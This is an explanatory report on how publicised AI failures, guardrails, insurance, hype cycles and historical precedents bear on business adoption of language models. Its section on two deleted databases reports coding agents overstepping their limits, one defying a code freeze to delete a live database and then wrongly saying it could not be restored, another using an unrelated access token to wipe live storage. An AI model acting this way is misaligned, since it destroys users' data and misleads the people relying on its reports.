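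Many companies do little testing designed for AI. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) describes a study of 101 American quality and technology leaders. Of the enterprises that regularly used AI, 37% had no named team responsible for its quality. QualiZeal, which sells testing services, co-produced the study.

Logs have a similar gap. They record what an agent did, but someone still has to judge whether it was right. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output.

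Companies rarely publish what human review costs them, but the cost clearly grows with the amount of work a model does. Suppose an agent proposes 200 software changes a day and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 33 hours, or a full day's work for about four engineers. If the company checks only the one change in 20 that could do serious harm, review takes less than two hours. Handing work over to people also has an ongoing cost, because employees have to be available to take it, as they were for the third of chats that Klarna's assistant did not handle.

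### How organisations respond to incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?*, first released in March 2026, is the broadest study of what organisations do after an AI failure. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from three public collections of incidents: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. For each entry, they used a language model to list the responses described in one news article and sort them into 32 types within eight broad categories. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, and the final data cover 6,893 of the others.

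The table gives the range across the three collections. An entry can count in several rows.

| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for the people involved | 10.8–16.5% |
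| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Restrictions therefore appear in about a fifth to a quarter of the classified entries, or 14% to 18% of all 9,705. This count includes permanent withdrawal of a product, a week's suspension and a change to a single feature, so permanent withdrawal must be less common than restrictions overall. Corrections are harder to count because the researchers spread them over several categories. The closest category is "Incident Response & Recovery", which covers containing the harm and restoring safe operation. It appears in 31% of the classified entries from the AI Incident Database (347 of 1,127).

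The study relies on news articles, and journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit than a quiet software fix. It also counts announced measures whether or not the organisation carried them out, and the entries cover all kinds of AI, not only language models.

The first article about an incident can also mislead, because it often appears before the organisation has settled on a response. The technology site CNET published AI-written articles that contained errors, and eventually corrected more than half of them. In January 2023 it told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. A researcher who read only the January news would have mistaken what was closer to a pause for a withdrawal.

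### Two deleted databases

Agents are the hardest case for guardrails, because less supervision saves more work but also allows more damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in a high count.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything, but it deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that he could not restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack reports that he asked on social media how anyone could use the product if it "ignores all orders".

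Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit was also working on better backups and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change code. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if the agent fails to follow an instruction such as a code freeze.

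PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, had a similar accident in late April 2026 while using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the agent ran into a problem with login details while working in a test environment. It then found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

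In the hosting company Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the work required. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to show more clearly how much access each token gives. Tom's Hardware reports that the founder of PocketOS stayed with Railway and offered to help improve its tools.

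Both suppliers responded within days by making the accident harder to repeat, and neither stopped customers from using agents. Their other customers got the new protection too, so a failure can change how a company uses AI even if its managers never hear of it. The protection may also lead companies to delegate more, since they have less reason to supervise an agent closely if they can undo its worst mistakes.

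The Amazon case is less clear, because the company disputes much of the reporting. According to Fortune (2026), an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 followed changes by its coding agent, Kiro, and Amazon attributed the outage to "user error". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers had set a goal for 80% of employees to use the agent each week. If later reports of compulsory approval by senior engineers are also correct, Amazon wanted its engineers to use AI more and to check its output more carefully.

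### Are companies supervising agents more closely?

VentureBeat's surveys suggest that companies became more cautious during the summer of 2026. Among respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents, the share that let some agents change live software based only on automated tests, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

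About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organisations that used such agents. If the July survey had a similar number, the standard error of the 19-point fall would be about six points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it. A greater risk is that the two surveys reached different kinds of people, because respondents chose to take part. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

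Other answers still give reason to doubt that practice changed so much in a month. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same weeks. Companies seldom adopt a product that fast, so the two groups probably differed in more than their job titles. A real return to human approval should have raised the share who expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, but that share hardly moved (31% and then 30%). The 56% also includes the 24% who were still working towards allowing unreviewed changes, along with the 32% who already allowed them, so much of the fall may have been in plans.

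Stevens and Kharazian conclude from Ramp's records of actual business activity that employees still start and supervise most AI use. If agents worked around the clock, about one-seventh of AI use, or 14.3%, would fall on a Sunday. Stevens found that Sunday's share of the tokens used by businesses fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions.

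The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The weekly pattern is the same whether employees read every change an agent makes or approve them all unread. A customer chatbot may also work without supervision and still be busiest on weekdays, when customers write.

Card transactions may also be the wrong comparison, because they include travel and meals, which continue at weekends more than office work does. If only 3% of the AI use that employees start themselves falls on a Sunday, agents running around the clock could account for 29% of all use, since (6.3 − 3) / (14.3 − 3) ≈ 0.29. The figures still make it unlikely that such agents account for most use.

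### Insurance

Insurers could pass the cost of AI failures on to companies that have never had one. If insurers expect more claims, they can charge every customer more, require safeguards or refuse to cover AI.

Many American insurers use standard policy wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that ISO has offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

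Insurers decide whether to add these clauses. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force, which is few for a country with millions of businesses.

The exclusions would not have mattered in most of the failures described so far, because general liability insurance does not normally pay for purely financial losses such as Moffatt's airfare or Deloitte's refund. Professional liability insurance is more relevant to errors in paid work, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading there too. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO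 Says*). So much ordinary software now contains AI that an insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether a loss arose from AI.

Some specialist insurers sell the missing cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal costs and damages if a customer's AI performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy might cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not one that had always been 85% accurate. According to Rosanes, as of August no insurer offered a replacement for the excluded cover in the "admitted" market, where state regulators oversee prices and policy wording.

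There is little sign so far that the exclusions or the new policies have changed how companies use models. Lucas reports that most brokers' clients have not checked whether their insurance covers AI, and a company cannot have restricted a chatbot because of an exclusion it does not know about. This could change as policies come up for renewal, particularly if insurers start asking who reviews a model's output.

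### The bans of 2023

The strictest guardrail is to forbid the tool. In early 2023 JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices that May, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and Apple also restricted the use of such tools. The main worry was confidentiality, because text that employees typed into the public service went to OpenAI, which could use it to train later models. These measures are therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to false answers.

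Restrictions at Samsung and JPMorgan delayed adoption until each company had a version it considered safe. Samsung announced its own language model in November 2023. In 2024, JPMorgan began giving employees an internal platform that runs outside developers' models under the bank's own controls, and it soon reached about 200,000 of them.

Employees do not always wait for approval before using AI. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of them, interviewees described unapproved use of AI as widespread, and one estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did it. This use often continued after the organisation introduced an approved tool. The remaining organisation reported none and attributed this to early, comprehensive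 blocking, though its managers may not have noticed any.

Unapproved use mostly involved people consulting public chatbots, and the researchers found no unapproved agents and no major incidents. But the company's other guardrails don't cover this use, because it cannot log or review work it does not know about. Unapproved use also distorts adoption figures, because a company with a ban may report in a survey that it does not use AI while many of its employees do. A ban can therefore reduce recorded adoption more than actual use.

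### Do guardrails slow adoption or make it possible?

The law firm BCLP found that guardrails add cost and delay. A small company may not be able to afford the vetting and training, which would help explain why only large organisations in McKinsey's survey expanded their use of agents over the past year. On this view, visible failures slow adoption indirectly, by making companies pay for more checks.

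Guardrails can also allow uses that a company would otherwise reject. Lorica (2026) gives two examples in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*. At the American utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate engineering simulations for electricity grid planning, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. The Singaporean bank DBS uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. Without human review, DBS would probably use agents much less for this work, because a bank is unlikely to let them assess borrowers unchecked. Lorica cautions that most published results of this kind come from suppliers or from the companies themselves.

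Which effect is larger depends on how selectively a company applies its guardrails. Suppose a model could do 100 tasks at a company. The company would use it without review for 60 of them and considers the other 40 too risky. Human review would make 30 of those 40 acceptable. If the company reviews only the risky tasks, it uses the model for 90. If it reviews everything, and the extra cost makes the model unprofitable for 20 of the original 60, it uses the model for 70. A stricter rule, or more expensive reviewers, could bring the total below 60.

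The evidence fits the second view better for high-stakes work and for guardrails that barely inconvenience users, such as Railway's 48-hour delay. The first view is more convincing where a company puts meeting notes through the same lengthy approval process as loan decisions. Railway could test part of this by checking its own records to see whether customers gave agents more access after it made deletions reversible.

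## The hype cycle and the record of earlier technologies

Businesses have used language models widely for only about four years, which is too short to show whether a delay in adoption becomes permanent. Older technologies provide a longer record. The best-known attempt to generalise from that record is the hype cycle, Gartner's curve of how expectations of a technology rise to a peak, fall and partly recover.

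### What the curve measures

According to the technology writer David Gerard, the idea behind Gartner's hype cycle came from Howard Fosdick, who observed in a 1992 magazine article that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick graphed this pattern but did not assume that every technology would follow it. Gartner's analyst Jackie Fenn adapted the graph for a 1995 report.

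In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) describe five phases. A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts attention, and press enthusiasm carries the technology to the "peak of inflated expectations". Companies then push the early products to their limits, some trials end in "highly publicized failures", and the technology slides into the "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", suppliers improve their products and customers learn where those products work. Mainstream companies adopt the technology on the "plateau of productivity". Gartner therefore treats visible failures as one cause of the slide into the trough.

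In 2003 Linden and Fenn labelled the vertical axis "visibility", which is not a measure of how many companies use the technology. *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, in The Irish Times, reports that Gartner's analysts place a technology on the curve partly by looking at stock market activity, press mentions and client enquiries. They decide the position by consensus, giving hype less weight as evidence about performance and adoption builds up. The fall in the curve therefore mostly reflects a loss of enthusiasm, while the recovery mostly reflects growth in use.

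Linden and Fenn write that almost nobody has adopted a typical technology at the peak, that often well under 5% of potential users have done so when the recovery begins, and that about 30% have when it reaches the plateau. By those figures, a technology in the trough has few users to lose. A manager who reads that language models have entered the trough learns about the mood of journalists and Gartner's clients, but not whether businesses have cancelled contracts.

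### How many technologies follow the curve

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed every emerging-technology chart that Gartner published from 2000 to 2016 for Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved along the curve roughly as described, including cloud computing and 3D printing. More than 50 appeared in only one year. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Mullany thinks people believe in the pattern partly because they remember successful technologies better than failed ones.

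The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended his work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Together, these estimates imply that out of 100 such technologies, about 50 would fall into the trough, of which 20 would recover and 30 would not. The other 50 would include steady successes as well as technologies that faded without much notice.

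These counts depend on judgement. For example, Mullany listed cloud computing among the few technologies that followed the curve, whereas The Economist wrote that it rose in "a pretty straight line", with neither euphoria nor a bust.

Academic tests have also found fault with the model. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. It compared Gartner's placement of three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power from gasified coal) with counts of news articles and internet searches. Steinert and Leifer concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and recommended a mathematical model to turn such data into a position on the curve. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own records and also found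 inconsistencies, but considered the idea of peaks and disappointments worth keeping.

Gartner allows for exceptions to the hype cycle. According to Linden and Fenn, "fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies pass through both repeatedly, and others become obsolete before they mature. With so many exceptions, the model is hard to refute and gives a manager little help in judging whether a technology now in the trough will recover.

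### When expectations fall and use grows

Gartner's 2014 chart of emerging technologies placed cloud computing in the trough, the stage at which excitement about a technology has faded. Customers were still renting far more computing over the internet, and Amazon's revenue from cloud services rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $4.6 billion in 2014 and $7.9 billion in 2015.

Generative AI has a similar record so far. In June 2024 Gartner announced that the technology had passed the peak of inflated expectations, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. That August, The Economist reported that the share of American firms using AI had slipped from 5.4% to 4.8%, as measured by the original Census question. The share then roughly doubled over the next year or so. In The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, a Gartner analyst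 described many bosses as sliding into the trough in 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users had by then doubled since February to some 800 million, but many of them were consumers, so that figure is weaker evidence of business adoption than the Census share.

A company can also be disappointed with a technology while expanding its use. Gartner (2026) finds that worries about generative AI have moved from what models can do to whether applications are reliable and profitable. It also finds that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expect to do so within two years.

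Language models fit Linden and Fenn's description of a fast-track technology better than their description of a typical one. Fast-track technologies tend to be easy to use, have several strong suppliers, rely on existing infrastructure and spread quickly from consumers to companies. An employee who had used ChatGPT at home needed only a web browser to use it at work. About a quarter of American firms now use AI, well above the level that Linden and Fenn associate with the trough.

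Lower expectations could still reduce use indirectly, by reducing research funding. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, simulates how expectations of a technology respond to its performance and to media attention, and how adoption affects the amount suppliers reinvest. Expectations overshoot in the simulation even though no overshoot was built in. If disappointed investors stopped paying for research, language models would improve more slowly, and companies waiting for better ones would wait longer. This is plausible, but the chart of expectations does not measure funding either.

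### The dot-com crash

Share prices can collapse while use of a technology keeps growing, as happened with the internet after March 2000. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% from its peak that month to October 2002. By The Economist's count, 135 big internet companies failed. Over the same period, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from 52% to 59%, according to the Pew Research Center, and annual online retail sales grew from about $28 billion to about $45 billion.

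The dot-com crash came because investors had paid too much for companies with little prospect of profit, not because they had discovered that the internet gave wrong answers, so it is poor evidence about reliability failures. The crash also reduced business investment in computers and communications equipment in 2001. But the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies had already laid remained usable even when their owners went bankrupt. An AI data centre would likewise outlast its owner, although its chips lose value much faster than buried cable.

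### Five technologies after visible failures

The five cases in the table involve failures of the technology itself. The measures of use differ among them, so the figures show the direction of change within each case but cannot be used to rank the cases.

| Technology | Visible failure | Use before | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Disappointing projects, no single event (about 1987–92) | Most large British organisations had project teams | About a third of early systems still thriving |
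| IBM Watson for Oncology | Leaked reports of unsafe advice (July 2018) | 230 hospitals, by IBM's count | IBM agreed to sell most of its health business (2022) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon storage outage (February 2017) | 21% of EU firms with 10 or more employees (2016) | 26% (2018) |
| Robotaxis | Uber death (March 2018), Cruise injury (October 2023) | About 10,000 paid Waymo rides a week (mid-2023) | 100,000 (August 2024), over 500,000 (November 2026) |
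| US nuclear power | Three Mile Island (March 1979) | About 12% of electricity, 2 reactor orders (1978) | 19% of electricity (1990), no orders for about 30 years |

**Expert systems** were programs that applied "if–then" rules, which programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer, used the best-known one, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. The trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies observed around 1990 that buyers had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years. But Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced early systems and found that companies had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse between 1987 and 1992. The market reached only about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted.

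Gill found that short-lived expert systems were abandoned because users did not accept them, developers left, priorities shifted, or companies struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it. Most had not missed their technical or economic goals, so wrong answers were apparently not the main cause. XCON had more than 6,000 rules by 1987, and its engineers expected to change about half of them each year. Later, *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations and found that they used expert systems very little, and often for routine work.

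Publicity exaggerated both the rise and the fall of expert systems. One participant recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the business never grew very large but drew undue attention. Government money also inflated the boom, as Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes, so part of the decline came from changes in public budgets. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares this period with the present boom and warns that a commercial bust also reduces research funding. Expert systems are a better example of private disappointment than of public failure, because companies gave them up after using them, much as they now abandon pilots of language models.

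IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to recommend cancer treatments. In July 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test case, the patient was bleeding severely and the software suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. According to the documents, the problem was that the software had been trained on a small number of invented patients. The hospital replied that the software gave this advice in testing, not to a real patient.

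Some hospitals had already lost interest by then. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, shelved a separate Watson project in 2016 after spending $62 million. A Danish hospital dropped Watson for Oncology after finding that its doctors agreed with the recommendations in only about a third of cases. Because these hospitals acted on their own experience, it is hard to say how much the leak itself discouraged adoption. IBM stayed in the business for more than three years after the leak, then agreed in January 2022 to sell most of it to an investment firm.

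**Cloud computing** had a very visible failure on 28 February 2017. An Amazon employee fixing a billing system mistyped a command and took too many servers offline, which disabled websites and apps across the United States for about four hours. Amazon then changed its software to remove servers more slowly and to refuse commands that would leave too few, a safeguard like the one Railway added after its customer's database disappeared. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 43% year over year in that quarter and 42% in the next, but revenue figures would not show whether cautious firms put off their first cloud contracts. Eurostat's figures on firms do not show a pause either, although they are too infrequent to rule out a short one.

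**Robotaxis** show how a failure can end a company's programme without ending the technology. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing there. Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and agreed to sell its self-driving division two years later. Its competitor Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix, also in Arizona, in December 2018.

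Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, followed a similar course. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, after officials said the company had withheld part of the video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. By then Waymo was giving more than ten times as many paid rides as before the accident. Losing a competitor may have helped Waymo, so its growth doesn't show that the accident did the industry no harm.

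Waymo has since had failures of its own. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. California and Waymo restricted the riskier use and let the rest continue, as a company does when it stops a chatbot from quoting prices but keeps it for other tasks.

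Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that one accident stopped. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on nearby residents' health. No American utility ordered another reactor for about 30 years.

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came too late to have caused the collapse in American reactor orders. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978, and they later cancelled all 13 ordered in those last four years. Demand for electricity was growing far more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, while interest rates and construction costs were rising.

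At most, Three Mile Island ended the remaining three or so orders a year and delayed a recovery. Slow growth in demand and the high interest rates of the early 1980s would have made a quick recovery unlikely even without the accident. The accident also affected plants already under construction, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes. Some utilities abandoned half-finished plants, but others completed theirs, so nuclear power's share of American electricity rose even though orders had ended.

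Nuclear power grew faster in France than in the United States after the accident, but the accident may explain little of the difference. The nuclear share of French electricity rose from about a quarter in 1980 to three-quarters in 1990. France had committed itself to reactors in 1974, had a single state-owned utility and lacked cheap coal and gas.

### What separates the cases

Five selected cases cannot show which factor matters most, particularly because several factors vary together. Nuclear power had the potential for severe harm, a powerful regulator and slow improvement, while cloud computing had none of these. Still, each difference suggests where public failures of language models might have lasting effects.

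Severe harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for businesses to abandon a technology. Companies abandoned most early expert systems even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody died from their advice, while robotaxis spread even after one killed someone. The severity of a failure seems to matter mainly to the organisation responsible and to the particular use. Most publicised errors by language models in business have caused financial losses or embarrassment, so they are closer to a cloud outage than to a reactor accident. The comparison with reactors also fails because a reactor has one purpose, whereas the same model may draft emails at one company and advise on drug doses at another. A death that followed bad medical advice could stop the model's medical use without affecting its use for email. An agent that disabled a power grid might have a wider effect, because it would raise doubts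 about agents in many industries.

Regulators halted Cruise's robotaxis and, for a time, new reactors immediately after public failures. Most companies can use a language model without anyone's permission, just as Amazon and its customers needed no licence to run or rent servers. Courts and consumer associations usually act after harm has occurred and against one organisation, as in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases. Regulators can intervene more broadly. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, although its complaints were mainly about privacy and the protection of minors. Supervisors of banks and hospitals could also restrict particular uses, but a regulator would find it harder to learn which employees use a chatbot in a browser than to inspect a fleet of robotaxis.

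Whether a failure hurts the whole technology depends partly on what customers can use instead. Passengers could switch from Cruise to Waymo and keep using robotaxis. Hospitals that dropped Watson could let their oncologists decide as before, and no rival product was good enough to win them over. Companies that use language models can switch to another developer's model or return the work to employees. Switching can take an afternoon if the company's software supports several models, while returning the work to employees means hiring or retraining them. Switching is therefore often easier than giving up language models, especially when the savings from using them are large. But switching does not help if the models share the fault, as they may with hallucination, or if the company's own documents caused the error.

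The faster a technology improves, the sooner bad news about it goes out of date. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1979 could expect to wait about ten years for it to run, so the utility had to judge the technology as it stood. Programmers improved XCON by rewriting rules one at a time. Developers of language models release new versions every few months, so a report about last year's model may not apply to the one on sale today. That should make delays short, because a manager who rejects a chatbot in January has reason to look again in the summer. But companies also give better models harder work. If a new model makes half as many mistakes but each one costs three times as much, total losses rise by half.

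Language models may vary most in how easily users can check their output. Cloud customers notice within minutes when a server stops responding, and they can compare a supplier's record over many months. An oncologist cannot check a treatment recommendation this way, because the outcome may take years to appear and no one can see how the patient would have done on another treatment. Doctors could only compare Watson's recommendations with their own. At one Indian hospital the two matched in 93% of breast cancer cases, which was reassuring but meant that doctors seldom learned anything new from Watson. When the recommendations differed, the doctors had little reason to trust Watson over themselves.

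Businesses use language models for some work they can check quickly and some they cannot. Engineers can test a piece of code and lawyers can look up a citation, so they can learn which errors to expect and keep using the tool. A manager who asks a model whether to enter a new market cannot check the answer for years. If the earlier cases are a guide, adoption in software development should recover quickly from publicised failures, while adoption for medical and strategic advice should be more vulnerable to them. Engineering teams account for a large share of AI spending, which fits this expectation, although they also adopted the tools early because models are good at writing code.

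Many employees use language models whether or not their company has approved them. None of the five earlier technologies spread mainly that way. A hospital's managers had to buy Watson, and a utility's directors had to order a reactor, so a frightened board could stop either purchase. Bad publicity may therefore delay official purchases of language models more than it delays their use, and in that respect the older cases probably overstate how much a public failure slows adoption.

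## Forecasts of an AI bust and what has happened since

Commentators and analysts have forecast an AI bust almost every year since 2023, and at least one prominent critic gave unreliability as the main cause. Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts, along with the optimistic ones from the same years.

### Three claims behind the word "bubble"

In a bubble, asset prices or investment rise well above what later earnings justify. People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI shares cost too much, that AI suppliers' revenue will not cover their investment, or that companies will stop using the technology. The claims about shares and suppliers can be true even if companies keep using AI.

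Suppose a supplier spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years, and investors value the supplier at $500 billion. A million companies each pay it $20,000 a year and save $30,000 a year by using its models. Over five years the supplier takes in $100 billion, but half of that goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. It recovers only $50 billion of its investment, and its shares turn out to be worth far less than investors paid. Each customer still gains $10,000 a year and has no reason to stop using the models. If the supplier goes bankrupt, someone who buys the data centres for $40 billion can charge the same prices and make a profit.

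Unreliability could make all three claims true by eliminating the customers' gain. If errors and checking for them cost each customer $12,000 a year, each would lose $2,000 a year by using the models. Customers would then leave, and the supplier would lose its revenue too.

### Gary Marcus and the argument from unreliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this argument the longest. In August 2023 he wrote in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* that nobody had good reason to expect a solution to hallucination soon, and that without one "the bubble could easily burst". He expected programmers to keep using the tools because they can find and fix the errors, but thought other paying customers "may lose heart quickly". His examples included a lawyer, apparently the one in *Mata v. Avianca*, whom a judge had rebuked for relying on ChatGPT.

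Marcus was right about programmers, since engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Contrary to his expectation, lawyers adopted AI quickly. He also doubted that OpenAI could justify its $29 billion valuation. Its annualized revenue alone is now about $50 billion.

Marcus later put dates on his forecasts. In July 2024 he declared the bubble over and wrote that users, clients and investors had all lost faith. The next month, he wrote in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* that he had just finished an essay predicting a collapse in 2025 and already thought that date was too late. He now expected a financial collapse within days or weeks, "likely before the end of the calendar year", though he added that the technology itself would not disappear. No such collapse happened in 2024 or 2025.

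At the end of 2025 Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for that year as correct. Those he listed were mostly about what models would fail to do, such as act reliably as agents, so the score is weak evidence about his financial forecasts. He also predicted that 2025 would prove to be the year of "the peak bubble", although valuations might rise further before they fell. This forecast is hard to refute because it allows for a rise of any size. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Evans (2026), and at about $1.5 trillion in November. The forecast fits the software company Oracle better, since its shares had fallen about 61% since Marcus identified the peak in September 2025.

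In *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) declared on 16 November that the bubble had finally popped. His reasons had changed since 2023, and he did not mention hallucination. He pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia, whose interim chief executive was expected to cut back its financing of AI customers, and to developers that still had no lasting technical advantage over competitors and were mostly unprofitable.

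### Forecasts that compare cost with revenue

Other sceptics compared AI revenue with spending on infrastructure. In 2023 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, estimated how much revenue would justify the spending on Nvidia's chips. He doubled Nvidia's expected annual sales, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled the result so that whoever uses the computing could earn a gross margin of 50%. By this method, sales of $50 billion require $200 billion of revenue. Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* repeated the calculation in June 2024 and implied that revenue was $500 billion short of the amount required.

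The required revenue has since risen far above Cahn's original figure. According to the newsletter StrictlyVC, in July 2026 he put the year's infrastructure spending at $1.5 trillion and the revenue needed to justify it at $3 trillion. At their latest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year, or about 4% of that $3 trillion. The comparison is harsh because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and every other seller, and because the equipment has several years to earn the money. But if companies invested $1.5 trillion every year, they would eventually need about $3 trillion in revenue every year.

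Cahn never expected customers to leave. In 2024 he wrote that overbuilding would mainly hurt investors, while cheaper computing would help the companies that build products with it. In *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, he forecast a year of delays for data centres but none for adoption, and wrote that "the fading of hype will have little impact on fundamentals". The Census Bureau's measure of adoption has risen from about 17% in November 2025 to 25%.

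In Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (June 2024), Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, argued that AI was not designed to solve the complex problems that would justify more than $1 trillion of investment. He also thought its costs might not fall as much as people expected. The price per token did fall sharply, but a company can still pay more overall if it uses more tokens for harder tasks.

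*At some point you've got to make money* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a podcast in which Covello reviewed his own record two years later. He called consumers' adoption of AI "magnificent" and said it had far exceeded his expectations. He had predicted that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta would rein in their spending if their share prices lagged for long enough, but they increased it. He attributed this to fear of missing out "at every level of the supply chain", which resembles the competitive pressure that Baumann and colleagues found among European firms. He had become more pessimistic about returns, and said that companies were in many ways losing more money on AI than two years earlier. He said that if people were still saying it was early in about two more years, "we might have a challenge".

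The economist Daron Acemoglu made a narrower claim in the same Goldman report. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* starts from estimates that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, and that automating 23% of those, or about 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. If automation cut the cost of each of these tasks by an average of about 14.4%, American productivity would be roughly 0.7% higher after a decade (0.046 × 0.144). In an economy of about $30 trillion, that would be about $200 billion a year. This is enough for many companies to keep using AI, but far too little to justify Cahn's $3 trillion unless other countries gained much more.

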